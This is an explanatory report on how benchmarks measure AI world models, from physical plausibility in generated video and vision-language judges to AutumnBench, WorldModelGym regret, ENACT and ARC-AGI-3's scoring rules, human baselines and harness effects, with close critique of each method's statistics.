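Zhang and colleagues found at least one mistake in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. They had chosen scenes with a clear physical event, so the rates for generated video in general are probably lower. The best model depended on the viewpoint. Kling 2.5 had the lowest rate in third-person videos (73.8%), but its rate in first-person videos was 96.4%. Wan 2.2 had the lowest rate there (83.5%).

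Experts with slow-motion playback may catch things that nobody else would. To check, Zhang and colleagues showed 16 untrained viewers an equal mix of real clips and generated clips with clear mistakes, and asked whether each was physically realistic. They measured the difference with

J = π_R − π_G

where π_R is the share of real clips that viewers accepted and π_G is the share of generated clips. A viewer who accepts 85% of the real clips and 50% of the faulty ones has a J of 35%. Someone who accepts everything, or guesses, has a J of zero.

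The viewers' J ranged from 25% to 37% for third-person videos and from 48% to 62% for first-person ones, depending on the generator. The viewers clearly noticed something, but a J of 25% is not high when every generated clip contains a clear mistake. One untrained viewer is a weak judge of a single third-person video, so human ratings need several raters or some training.

### AI models as judges

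Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a vision-language model to judge whether a video is plausible. Zhang and colleagues gave ten such models the same test as the untrained viewers. The best J was 19.1% for third-person videos and 9.8% for first-person videos, the kind that people judged more accurately. The models accepted most of the faulty videos, and Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the third-person ones and 90.1% of the first-person ones. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* also concludes that vision-language models are not yet reliable judges of physics.

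*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of the question greatly affects how well vision-language models judge whether a generated video is physically plausible. The study had people rate 439 generated videos of robots and compared their ratings with the answers of ten models. It measured each model's AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen plausible video higher than a randomly chosen implausible one. Guessing gives 0.5. When asked directly whether a video was plausible, the models averaged 0.53. When the question listed specific errors, such as objects that vanish or move without contact, eight of the ten improved. The AUC of Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.55 to 0.75 on ordinary prompts.

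An AUC of 0.75 can still be misleading if the generators differ in quality. Milkey and colleagues tested a "judge" that ignored the videos and scored each one with its generator's average human rating. On the videos with unusual instructions, it reached an AUC of 0.72, while their full system, which combined ten models with measurements of motion, reached 0.71. A judge can thus agree well with people across several generators even if it cannot pick the better of two videos from the same generator. The full system could do this to some extent, with an AUC of 0.67 within generators.

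A judge can pick the best of several videos from one generator, and Physics-IQ can be used to test how well it picks because the benchmark has a recording of the real outcome. Internò and colleagues had the generator MAGI-1 make 16 continuations of each three-second clip and let different judges choose one. With no selection, the Physics-IQ score was 50.0. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, raised it to about 55. A judge based on V-JEPA 2's prediction error reached 62.3, and GeoPhys, the team's measure of how smoothly a video moves through the internal space of image encoders, reached 64.5. Always choosing the best video by comparison with the recording would have given 72.9, so GeoPhys achieved about 63% of the possible gain and Qwen3-VL about a quarter.

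That is a better test of GeoPhys than its 93.3% on the matched pairs of IntPhys 2. Each of its four encoders alone was right on only 59% to 62% of those pairs, and a majority vote was right on 77.5%. GeoPhys reached 93.3% by following whichever encoder was most confident on each pair, a rule that other researchers should test on new data. Generated videos also don't come in matched pairs. When Internò and colleagues scored the IntPhys 2 videos on one common scale, the AUC was 0.82.

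GeoPhys also can't detect when a video is played backwards. The reversed video follows the same path in the opposite direction, so a puddle rising into a glass gets the same score as water spilling out of it.

### Plausible videos that ignore the prompt

All these judges look for visible mistakes, but a video without any can still show the wrong physics. If a prompt describes molasses, a video in which it pours like tea is wrong, however realistic it looks. Milkey and colleagues built PhysicsLENS, published in October 2026, to separate these two problems. They took 80 starting frames from recordings of robots and wrote a normal prompt for each. For 30 of the frames, they also wrote a second prompt that kept the task but added a property the picture doesn't show. For example, the tea in a teapot might be as thick as molasses, or a tape dispenser might be extremely heavy.

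Four generators made one video per prompt. People rated each video's plausibility from 1 to 4 and recorded whether the robot finished its task. For the 119 usable videos with a hidden property, they also rated from 1 to 4 how well the outcome reflected it. Counting ratings of 3 and 4 as a yes gives these results:

| | Follows the stated property | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | 13 | 34 |
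| **Implausible** | 15 | 57 |

Of the 47 plausible videos, 34 did not reflect the property. For the molasses prompt, all four generators produced videos in which the liquid poured believably but did not look thick. Other videos reflected the property but were implausible. In one, the heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed where it was, but the robot's hand passed through it.

Plausible videos followed the property 28% of the time and implausible ones 21% of the time, so across all four generators, plausibility seems almost unrelated to whether a model used the information. The link is stronger without MAGI-1 4.5B Distill, which accounts for 21 of the 34. Among the other three generators, half of the plausible videos followed the property, compared with less than a quarter of the implausible ones.

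Milkey and colleagues made only one video per prompt, so they can't tell how often a second attempt would have gone better. The prompts also contradict what the picture suggests, which makes them harder than most instructions a robot would receive. *PhyWorldBench* goes further, using prompts that describe impossible events to test whether a generator follows the text or defaults to familiar motion.

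### The nearly motionless video

MAGI had the highest average plausibility of the four generators on the hidden-property prompts, 3.1 out of 4, but it completed only 6.7% of the tasks, while HunyuanVideo and Cosmos completed about 70%. In many of MAGI's videos the robot barely moved, and raters scored one nearly still video as fully plausible. The raters were following their instructions, because a robot that stands still breaks no law of physics, but this means a model could top a plausibility ranking without predicting anything.

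Any score that only counts mistakes has the same weakness. Viewers in Physion-Eval accepted a clip if they saw no clear fault, so a frozen one would usually pass. GeoPhys could even favour a frozen clip, because two of its signals, the variation in speed and the acceleration, are zero when nothing changes. In the experiment with 16 continuations, the chosen videos contained less motion as the Physics-IQ score rose. Internò and colleagues interpret this as the removal of false motion. The chosen videos did match the real recordings better, which partly supports that interpretation.

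Comparing a generated video with a recording protects against rewarding videos in which nothing moves. If a ball crosses the real scene but the generated video is still, the spatial overlap is zero. The new Physics-IQ formula weakens this protection slightly because pixel error now counts for a quarter of the score. Most of a picture is background, so a still video can have a fairly low pixel error. If its error were three times that of the second take, the video would get a third of that quarter, or about 8 points out of 100. Without a recording, the simplest protection is to report task completion or the amount of motion alongside plausibility, as PhysicsLENS does with completion.

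### Standings in late 2026

The highest score here on the original Physics-IQ is 64.5, which MAGI-1 reached when GeoPhys chose from 16 of its videos. On the verified version, Grok Imagine Video scored highest of the six models, with 34.8. Most of this gap comes from how the models were tested rather than from the generators themselves. MAGI-1 received three seconds of video and had 16 attempts, while Grok received a single frame and was scored on its average result. Given only a single frame, MAGI-1 scored 38.6 with GeoPhys.

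Newer generators appear in rankings from China. In October 2026, Einsia AI published a test of physical laws with scenes such as a falling ball, light striking a mirror and a stone inside melting ice. The top score was 57, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026). On 24 November, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, ranked 16 video generators on 1,113 items. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32. Closed models averaged 48.7, and models with public weights averaged 30.3. The best model with public weights, MiniMax H3, came eighth.

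Kling 4.0's score of 53.32 covers 14 abilities and 31 narrower indicators. Physics is only part of that, so a model could be much weaker at physics than its total suggests. The academy named physical laws, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning among the models' weaknesses, which makes this more likely.

Reporting scores to two decimal places also overstates the test's precision. If each item were scored right or wrong, the standard error on 1,113 items would be about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. Indicators would average only about 36 items each, with a standard error of around 8 points. The 18-point gap between closed and public models is too large to be luck.

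The academy's president, Wang Zhongyuan, complained in June that many existing tests focus on video generation, which he did not consider the core ability of a world model (recalled in 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场*, 2026). The academy's own ranking of world models still tests video generators, alongside three separate rankings for reasoning and robot control. For now, the score of 53.32 can only be used to compare the 16 models on this mix of items. 智东西's account gives no human baseline and no score for real footage. The academy could provide a score for real footage by running recordings through the same scoring, as Physics-IQ does with its second takes. Kling 4.0 would have a long way to go if real videos scored 95, but would be close to the limit of what the test can measure if they scored 60.

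## How can a test find out what an agent learned about an environment?

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to choose what to try, such as turning a knob to find out which burner it controls, whereas video benchmarks show a model events that someone else chose and filmed. A benchmark for this kind of learning has to let the agent experiment and then check what it learned. Checking is the harder part, because an agent may be able to pass a single task, such as boiling an egg, with a memorised routine, and questions in words exclude agents without language.

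*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest, designed to avoid both problems. The agent first explores an environment without rewards or goals. It then gets a goal in a changed version of that environment. Ideally, only an agent with a correct model of the original environment can reach the goal.

### Turning a question into a challenge

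WorldTest describes an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) without rewards:

M = (S, A, O, T, Ω)

S, A and O are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. The *transition function* T describes the environment's dynamics as the probability of each next state after an action, such as turning the knob under a pot. The *observation function* Ω gives the probability of each observation.

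An *environment-level question* is one whose answer depends on these rules as a whole. "Could this pot boil over if nobody touched the knob?" is an environment-level question, while "Did it boil over in this recording?" is not. Formally, such a question is a function q that takes a whole environment M and returns an answer. A second function, τ, turns the question into a challenge:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

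Here ξ stands for the details of one particular challenge, such as which goal the agent must reach. M′ is the changed environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. A test then has six steps:

1. The agent learns what type of task is coming, but not the details.
2. It explores M for as long as it likes and can reset M to its starting state at any time.
3. When the agent decides to move on, the software picks ξ and builds the challenge.
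4. The agent uses what it has learned to form a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action from what it has seen so far.
5. It follows this policy in M′ for H steps.
6. R converts the resulting observations and actions into a score.

Only the agent's behaviour counts, so the same test works for people, language models and other programs.

### One small world and three tasks

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 worlds made of coloured cells on a grid, usually 16 by 16. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129 problems. The agent can press one of four arrow keys, click on a cell or wait. Fifteen of the worlds imitate physical phenomena such as buoyancy or plant growth, and others resemble board games or old video games. Seventeen of the 43 worlds involve chance.

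Warrier and colleagues illustrate the format with a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe. One treasure is visible as a gold cell, while hidden ones look like empty black cells until the agent clicks them. A blue bar along the top shows the probe's distance from the nearest treasure, with a random error of up to one cell. By exploring, an agent could discover that the bar flickers even when the probe stands still, and that it disappears only when the probe is on a treasure. The three tasks could then look like this.

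In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent steps through a recording in which parts of the later frames are hidden, then chooses one of six ways to fill in the last frame. It scores 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bar disappears while the probe is on a cell that looks empty. The probe moves away, and the recording then shows a click on that cell. If the last frame hides the cell, the right answer has gold there.

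In *change detection*, the agent plays in a copy of the world in which one rule changes at some point. For example, the right arrow might start to move the probe left. The agent has to name the first frame that shows the change. A surprising reading of the bar doesn't count if the old rules allow it, because the change begins with the first observation that would have been impossible before. If this happens at frame t* and the agent names frame t, the score is

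- 0 if t is earlier than t* − 1
- 1 if t is t* − 1 or t*
- 1.377 / (1 − x·e⁻ˣ) − 1.178 if t is later than t*, where x = t/t*

If the change comes at frame 20, an answer of frame 40 scores 0.71 and an answer of frame 60 scores 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer.

In *planning*, the agent receives a picture of part of the grid and has to make the real grid match it, without resets. For example, if the picture shows a gold cell in the bottom right corner with the probe beside it, the agent has to click on the treasure hidden in that corner and then move the probe next to it. The score is again 1 or 0.

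### Results on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and later added Claude Opus 4.6. The models received each grid as a table of colour names:

| | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
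| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |

The human reference, the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, outscored the five original models in every task type. It scored 90.2% overall, compared with 27.5% for o3, the best of the five, and 39.9% for Opus 4.6. Opus improved a great deal on masked frames and planning but not on change detection. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap in late 2026 is probably smaller.

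Some of these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. On masked frames, guessing scores 17% on average. In planning, a program that pressed random keys reached the goal within 1,000 steps 40% of the time, more often than any of the five original models. It always succeeded in nine of the 43 worlds, so an agent with enough time can reach those goals without a correct model of the environment. The language models probably took far fewer steps, because Claude 4 Sonnet's complete history averaged only about 13,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) by the end of a test, enough for at most about 50 grids of the usual size. A planning score that accounted for the number of steps would be better evidence of a world model.

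Change detection has a similar weakness. Random key presses triggered the rule change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average. A program that pressed random keys for 1,000 steps and then named the last frame would therefore score at least 16% (0.8 × 0.2), a higher score than three of the five original models got.

Each model attempted each problem only once. With 129 problems, the standard error of an overall score near 27% is about four points, so o3's two-point lead over Claude 4 Sonnet means little. The wording of the instructions may also matter. On a subset of 24 problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a version that another tool had refined. Warrier and colleagues describe the differences between prompts as mostly modest, but this drop is large, although with so few problems some of it may be luck. Neither sampling error nor prompt wording could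 explain a gap of 50 points or more between the models and the human reference.

Warrier and colleagues also ranked the five original models by cost per problem. Scores rose with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. They interpret those 18 as a sign of reasoning limits that more computing power cannot overcome. This conclusion is too strong, because they compared different companies' models rather than one model given different amounts of time to think, and they had only three results per model in each world. The 18 worlds also tended to be either very easy or very hard, and a better model has little room to show its advantage at either extreme.

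Across the six models, scores on AutumnBench had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. For the change-detection task alone, the correlation was only 0.26. This may mean that change detection measures an ability that other benchmarks miss, as Warrier and colleagues suggest. But the low scores on this task may be mostly noise, which would also lower the correlation.

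### Resets and first impressions

A reset lets an agent run a controlled experiment. After pressing right twice and clicking, it can reset the world, press right twice again, and wait instead of clicking. If the world has no element of chance, any difference in the result comes from the click. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People used it at least once in every world, though each world had about 60 human attempts and only three by each model.

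The way people used resets is better evidence. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before and after each reset, and measured the longest series of actions that appeared in both in the same order. If the agent pressed right, right, click and up before the reset, and right, right, click and down after it, three of the four actions match, giving a ratio of 0.75. People averaged 0.64, while the models' averages ranged from 0.19 (o3) to 0.36 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). This suggests that people often repeated a sequence with a small variation, as a careful experimenter would.

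Warrier and colleagues leave it to future work to establish whether better experiments cause the higher scores. Another of their measurements suggests that resets are only part of the explanation. They measured the share of each world's conditional rules, such as "clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it", that people and models triggered at least once during exploration. People triggered 92.5% of the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 82.5%, although it skipped resets more often than any other model. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it triggered more rules, but the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.40. Claude 4 Sonnet solved only about a quarter of the problems despite triggering most of the rules, so much of the difficulty must come after exploration, in working out the rules or applying them.

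Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show how this can happen. The world begins with a single blue cell that moves by itself, partly at random. Claude pressed each arrow key, saw the cell move, and concluded that the left arrow moved it right and the other three moved it left. Its notes on the exploration phase do not mention waiting, which would have revealed that the cell moved without a key press. It also concluded that clicks had no effect.

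The recording in the test phase contradicted both conclusions. The cell moved up and down while nobody pressed a key, and more blue cells appeared after clicks. Claude noted these differences, but it explained the movement first as an oscillation and then as a steady climb, and its notes never mention chance as a possible cause. Warrier and colleagues report that models often recognise such contradictions but still base their predictions on the original rules. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common the problem is.

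### Testing the world model alone

An agent can also have a perfect world model and use it badly. Warrier and colleagues built a program with direct access to the code of every world. For masked frames, it ran the code 10,000 times and chose the best-matching option. For planning, it searched action sequences up to ten steps long. People still outscored it on all three tasks. Warrier and colleagues call the program an upper bound on masked frames and change detection for any method that predicts the next state, but since people scored higher, it is a bound only on this way of using the code. A low AutumnBench score may therefore reflect poor exploration, a poor model of the world or poor use of a good model.

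Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, remove exploration and planning from the test. They built ten simulated physics tasks, including a falling ball, a pendulum, a spinning top and colliding balls. The world models receive the complete state, including positions and speeds that a camera could not measure directly, and the forces applied at each step. There are no rewards, and all the models learn from the same randomly generated episodes. After seeing ten real steps, a model has to predict the next 90 from the forces alone, without any correction. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted and true states, so lower is better:

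| | Spinning top | Rolling cylinder | Ball on a string | Pong (video game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 545.7 |
| Diffusion model | 2.3 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 332.8 |
| MoSim | 0.63 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 2,683.9 |

The columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column. MoSim learns an equation for how the state changes from moment to moment. This suits smooth physical motion but not Pong, where the state can change abruptly. MoSim also had an advantage in the physics tasks, because the researchers told it which numbers were positions and which were speeds.

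Predicting 90 steps in a row is hard because each prediction starts from the previous one. If an error grows by 5% per step, it is about 80 times as large after 90 steps. MoSim was accurate at first, but its errors grew exponentially on longer predictions. Errors can also shrink in later steps, as they did for the spinning top, probably because the top had come to rest.

This design shows which kind of motion a model gets wrong. It doesn't test whether the model can infer hidden speeds from what a camera shows or decide which experiments to run. Low prediction error also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Smolyanskiy (2026) trained a world model on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, and tested versions saved at different points in training. The predictions kept improving long after the results of planning with the model had collapsed. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) similarly treats accurate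 one-step prediction as necessary but not sufficient for planning.

### Regret as a measure of a world model

WorldModelGym, the benchmark from Reka, measures how much reward an agent loses by trusting a world model. Each question starts from a fixed moment in a game or robot task and offers five sequences of actions. One is random, and the other four are variations that look alike. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, which here usually means a simulator, and knows the total reward, or *return*, of each. The world model predicts the five returns from the last eight frames, and the software picks the sequence with the highest prediction. The main score is the *normalised regret*:

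regret = (G_best − G_picked) / (G_best − G_worst)

G_best, G_picked and G_worst are the true returns of the best sequence, the sequence the model picks and the worst sequence. Reka uses the random sequence as the worst one. A model's regret is 0 if it picks the best sequence and 1 if it picks the random one.

In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button. The first two columns below show the real returns. The predictions of models A, B and C are invented to show how regret differs from prediction error:

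| Sequence | Real return | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 610 | 100 | 440 |
| 2 | 272 | 280 | 90 | 450 |
| 3 | 265 | 260 | 80 | 265 |
| 4 | 211 | 205 | 70 | 211 |
| 5 (random) | 33 | 40 | 60 | 33 |
| **Average error** | | 7 | 211 | 72 |
| **Regret** | | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |

Models A and B both pick sequence 1 and have zero regret, although B's predictions are wrong by 211 on average, because regret depends only on which sequence a model picks. B would do badly if someone needed the actual numbers, for example to decide whether pressing the button was worth the electricity. Model C has about a third of B's error but picks sequence 2, so its regret is (620 − 272) / (620 − 33) = 0.59. Reka also reports prediction error, to distinguish models like A from models like B.

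Reka's diagram describes a regret of 1 as "no better than random", which is easy to misread. It means the model chose the random sequence. A program that picked one of the five sequences by chance would have an average regret of 0.58 in this example, so a model that averaged 0.58 over many such questions would be no better than guessing. Guessing would also give zero regret one time in five, so a single correct choice is weak evidence.

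The software fixes each sequence in advance, whereas a real robot would look again after each movement and correct its course. A version Reka published a month earlier came closer to that. A trained agent acted in the real environment but saw only frames the world model predicted, with occasional corrections from real frames. The score was the agent's return under these conditions divided by its normal return. An agent that normally earned 100 points but only 60 with predicted frames would give the world model a score of 0.6.

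The change also affected which models can take part. The earlier version required pictures, which excluded predictors that work only on compressed representations. The new one accepts these predictors but requires predictions of reward, which a plain video generator does not make. Both versions test an environment through a single reward, so a world model could predict the button task perfectly and be wrong about everything else on the table. AutumnBench, by contrast, has three different tasks for each world.

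### Actions and their effects

A model that understands how an environment works should be able to reason from actions to effects and from effects to actions. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests both with 8,972 questions about simulated household chores, seen through a robot's camera. In the *forward* task, the model receives the first picture and the actions in order, and has to put the later pictures in order. In the *inverse* task, it receives the pictures in order and has to put the actions in order. Neither task requires the model to generate images, so the test works for any model that accepts pictures and text.

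The questions contain between three and ten pictures. These are the shares of neighbouring steps that fit together correctly:

| | 3 pictures | 6 pictures | 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, forward | 84.6% | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5, inverse | 86.3% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, forward | 86.1% | 60.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, inverse | 87.9% | 70.0% | 56.6% |
| People, forward | 93.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
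| People, inverse | 92.1% | 94.3% | 96.3% |

The two models came fairly close to people on the shortest sequences but fell far behind on longer ones. Both dated from 2025, so newer models may do better. Most models did better on the inverse task, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models are better at looking back through text than at imagining the visual results of actions. But the inverse task may be easier simply because it requires sorting short descriptions, while the forward task requires sorting pictures.

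In the paper's analysis of GPT-5's errors on the inverse task, 41.8% were changes the model left out of a step and 41.8% were changes it wrongly added. This balance, which Wang and colleagues call remarkable, follows from the format. The model can only rearrange a fixed list, so a change missing from one step must turn up in another. The numbers therefore do not show that the model overlooks some events and invents others.

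ENACT's greatest limit as a test of environment dynamics is how it describes actions. An action in the forward task is a list of changes, such as "the fridge is now open" and "the tomato is inside the fridge". The model is given the result and only has to find the picture that matches it. This tests whether a model can keep track of a changing scene from a moving camera, which a household robot needs to do. To test prediction, the question would have to describe only the robot's movement, such as the gripper pulling the handle, and leave the model to work out that the fridge opens.

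## What does the near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 show?

In AutumnBench, the agent explores freely and then receives a goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, never describes the goal, so the player must discover both the goal and the rules by acting. At its release in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. This score is strong evidence that a model can learn how an unfamiliar environment works, but part of the rise came from a change of harness, and the percentages are easy to misread.

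### Games without instructions

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format of the games. On each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, apart from short animations that show the result of an action. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to submit its moves. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody explains that there is a maze or that the guards are dangerous.

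Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. The designers used only ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue others. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

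A weakness of AutumnBench's planning task was that random key presses often reached the goal. ARC-AGI-3's designers allowed random play to win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. They were more lenient with opening levels, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models through the companies' own servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The remaining 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, because ARC Prize had seen signs that its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, were in models' training data. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that public scores are poor evidence of learning.

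### The scoring rule

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

A model that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions to penalise models that try everything until something works. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

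Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions:

| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | fails | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **2.41** |

The model completes 80% of the levels, but its score for the game is 2.41/15, or about 16%. Without squaring, it would score 29%.

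Two caps limit what a model can gain from being faster than people. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15, or 67%, for a model that fails only the last of five levels. There is also a cap of 115% on each level, and here the technical report contradicts itself. Its text limits the level score to 115%, but its formula is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

This formula applies the cap before squaring, so a level can score up to 1.15², or 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, matches the text instead. If a model takes half as many actions as people on the first four levels and twice as many on the last, its game score is 85% under the documentation's rule and 96.5% under the formula.

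Under either version, strong results on some levels can make up for a slow one. In the five-level game, a model that earned 115% on the first four levels could take 11 actions on the last and still score 100%. A score of 100% therefore does not always mean that a model matched or beat the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says it does.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a slower run would earn less than 4% on that level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on one level cannot try the later ones. Suppose a model needed 60 actions to work out the first level, which exceeded the limit, and would then have matched the baseline on the other four. It would score about 94% without the cut-off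 and zero with it. Such cases may be rare, but the score would not distinguish a slow start from a complete failure to learn.

### The human baseline

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no instructions, a single attempt and a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

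At first, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median number of actions among players who completed the level. If an even number of players completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 41 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 24 and the new one 30, so a model that takes 30 actions would score 64% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

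ARC Prize made the change because luck had too much influence. In at least one level, an early choice that players could only guess at could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115% at the same time, because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall. It says the two changes together raised scores for people and AI by only about half a percentage point.

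The new baseline is still more demanding than "median human" suggests, because it excludes people who failed a level. In the public game bp35, only two of 14 players finished the last level, so that level's baseline comes from the slower of the two.

ARC Prize also describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people independently completed every level of each game. This does not mean that a typical person could solve all the games, or that any one person did. In ARC Prize's table for the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a full solution. All ten people who played the easiest game, r11l, solved it.

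The 100% figure also results from how ARC Prize selected the games, since it revised or dropped any that fewer than two people solved. A game that each person has a 20% chance of solving would still pass this test about 62% of the time with ten players.

The launch announcement contrasted this 100% with AI scores below 1%, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is squared efficiency. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the AI scoring rule. The gap in March was therefore much smaller than 99 points, but still very large.

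### Results from March to November 2026

These are scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses features of the company's own software to preserve the model's reasoning between turns:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
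| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 must come from the adapter, because Faisal reports that the model leads the standard ranking with 81.2%.

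The standard set-up also changed slightly over this period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread about a model that scored 1.5%, reports that the organisers had reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. The March scores therefore come from a somewhat less helpful prompt.

Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level with four times as many actions as people would score only 6%, rather than 25%. But this does not explain most of the early failures. Until Claude Opus 5 came out in July, models in the official tests had completed just one public game between them, so a gentler scoring rule would still have left them with poor results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the new model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. That brought the total to six of 25, according to The Decoder's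 *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

By November, the benchmark no longer separated the best models when they used the adapter. The five highest scores in ARC Prize's list range from 97.5% to 100%. With 55 games, the saturation index described earlier is about 0.82, although its formula assumes each answer is either right or wrong. Under the standard harness, the leaders are still far apart and rank in a different order, with Fable 5.2 almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

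ARC-AGI-3 also still separates weaker models, sometimes more clearly than its predecessor does. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of static grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Different harnesses may explain some of this gap, but a model that is good at inferring a rule from a few finished examples can evidently be poor at finding one by experiment.

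### Memory between turns

ARC Prize originally decided against using elaborate harnesses, the software built around a model, for its official scores because developers can put their own strategies into them. An early trial seemed to support this policy. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and that the format in which models received the grids was not limiting their performance.

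The trial weakly supports either conclusion. The harness builders had worked with three other games, so both games in the trial were new to them, and the harness carried over to one of the two. The harness also let the model search its own history with code, so better memory may explain the jump in score.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that memory was a large part of the problem. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and short notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 grids at most, while some levels take people around 50 actions.

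OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises old history when the record grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

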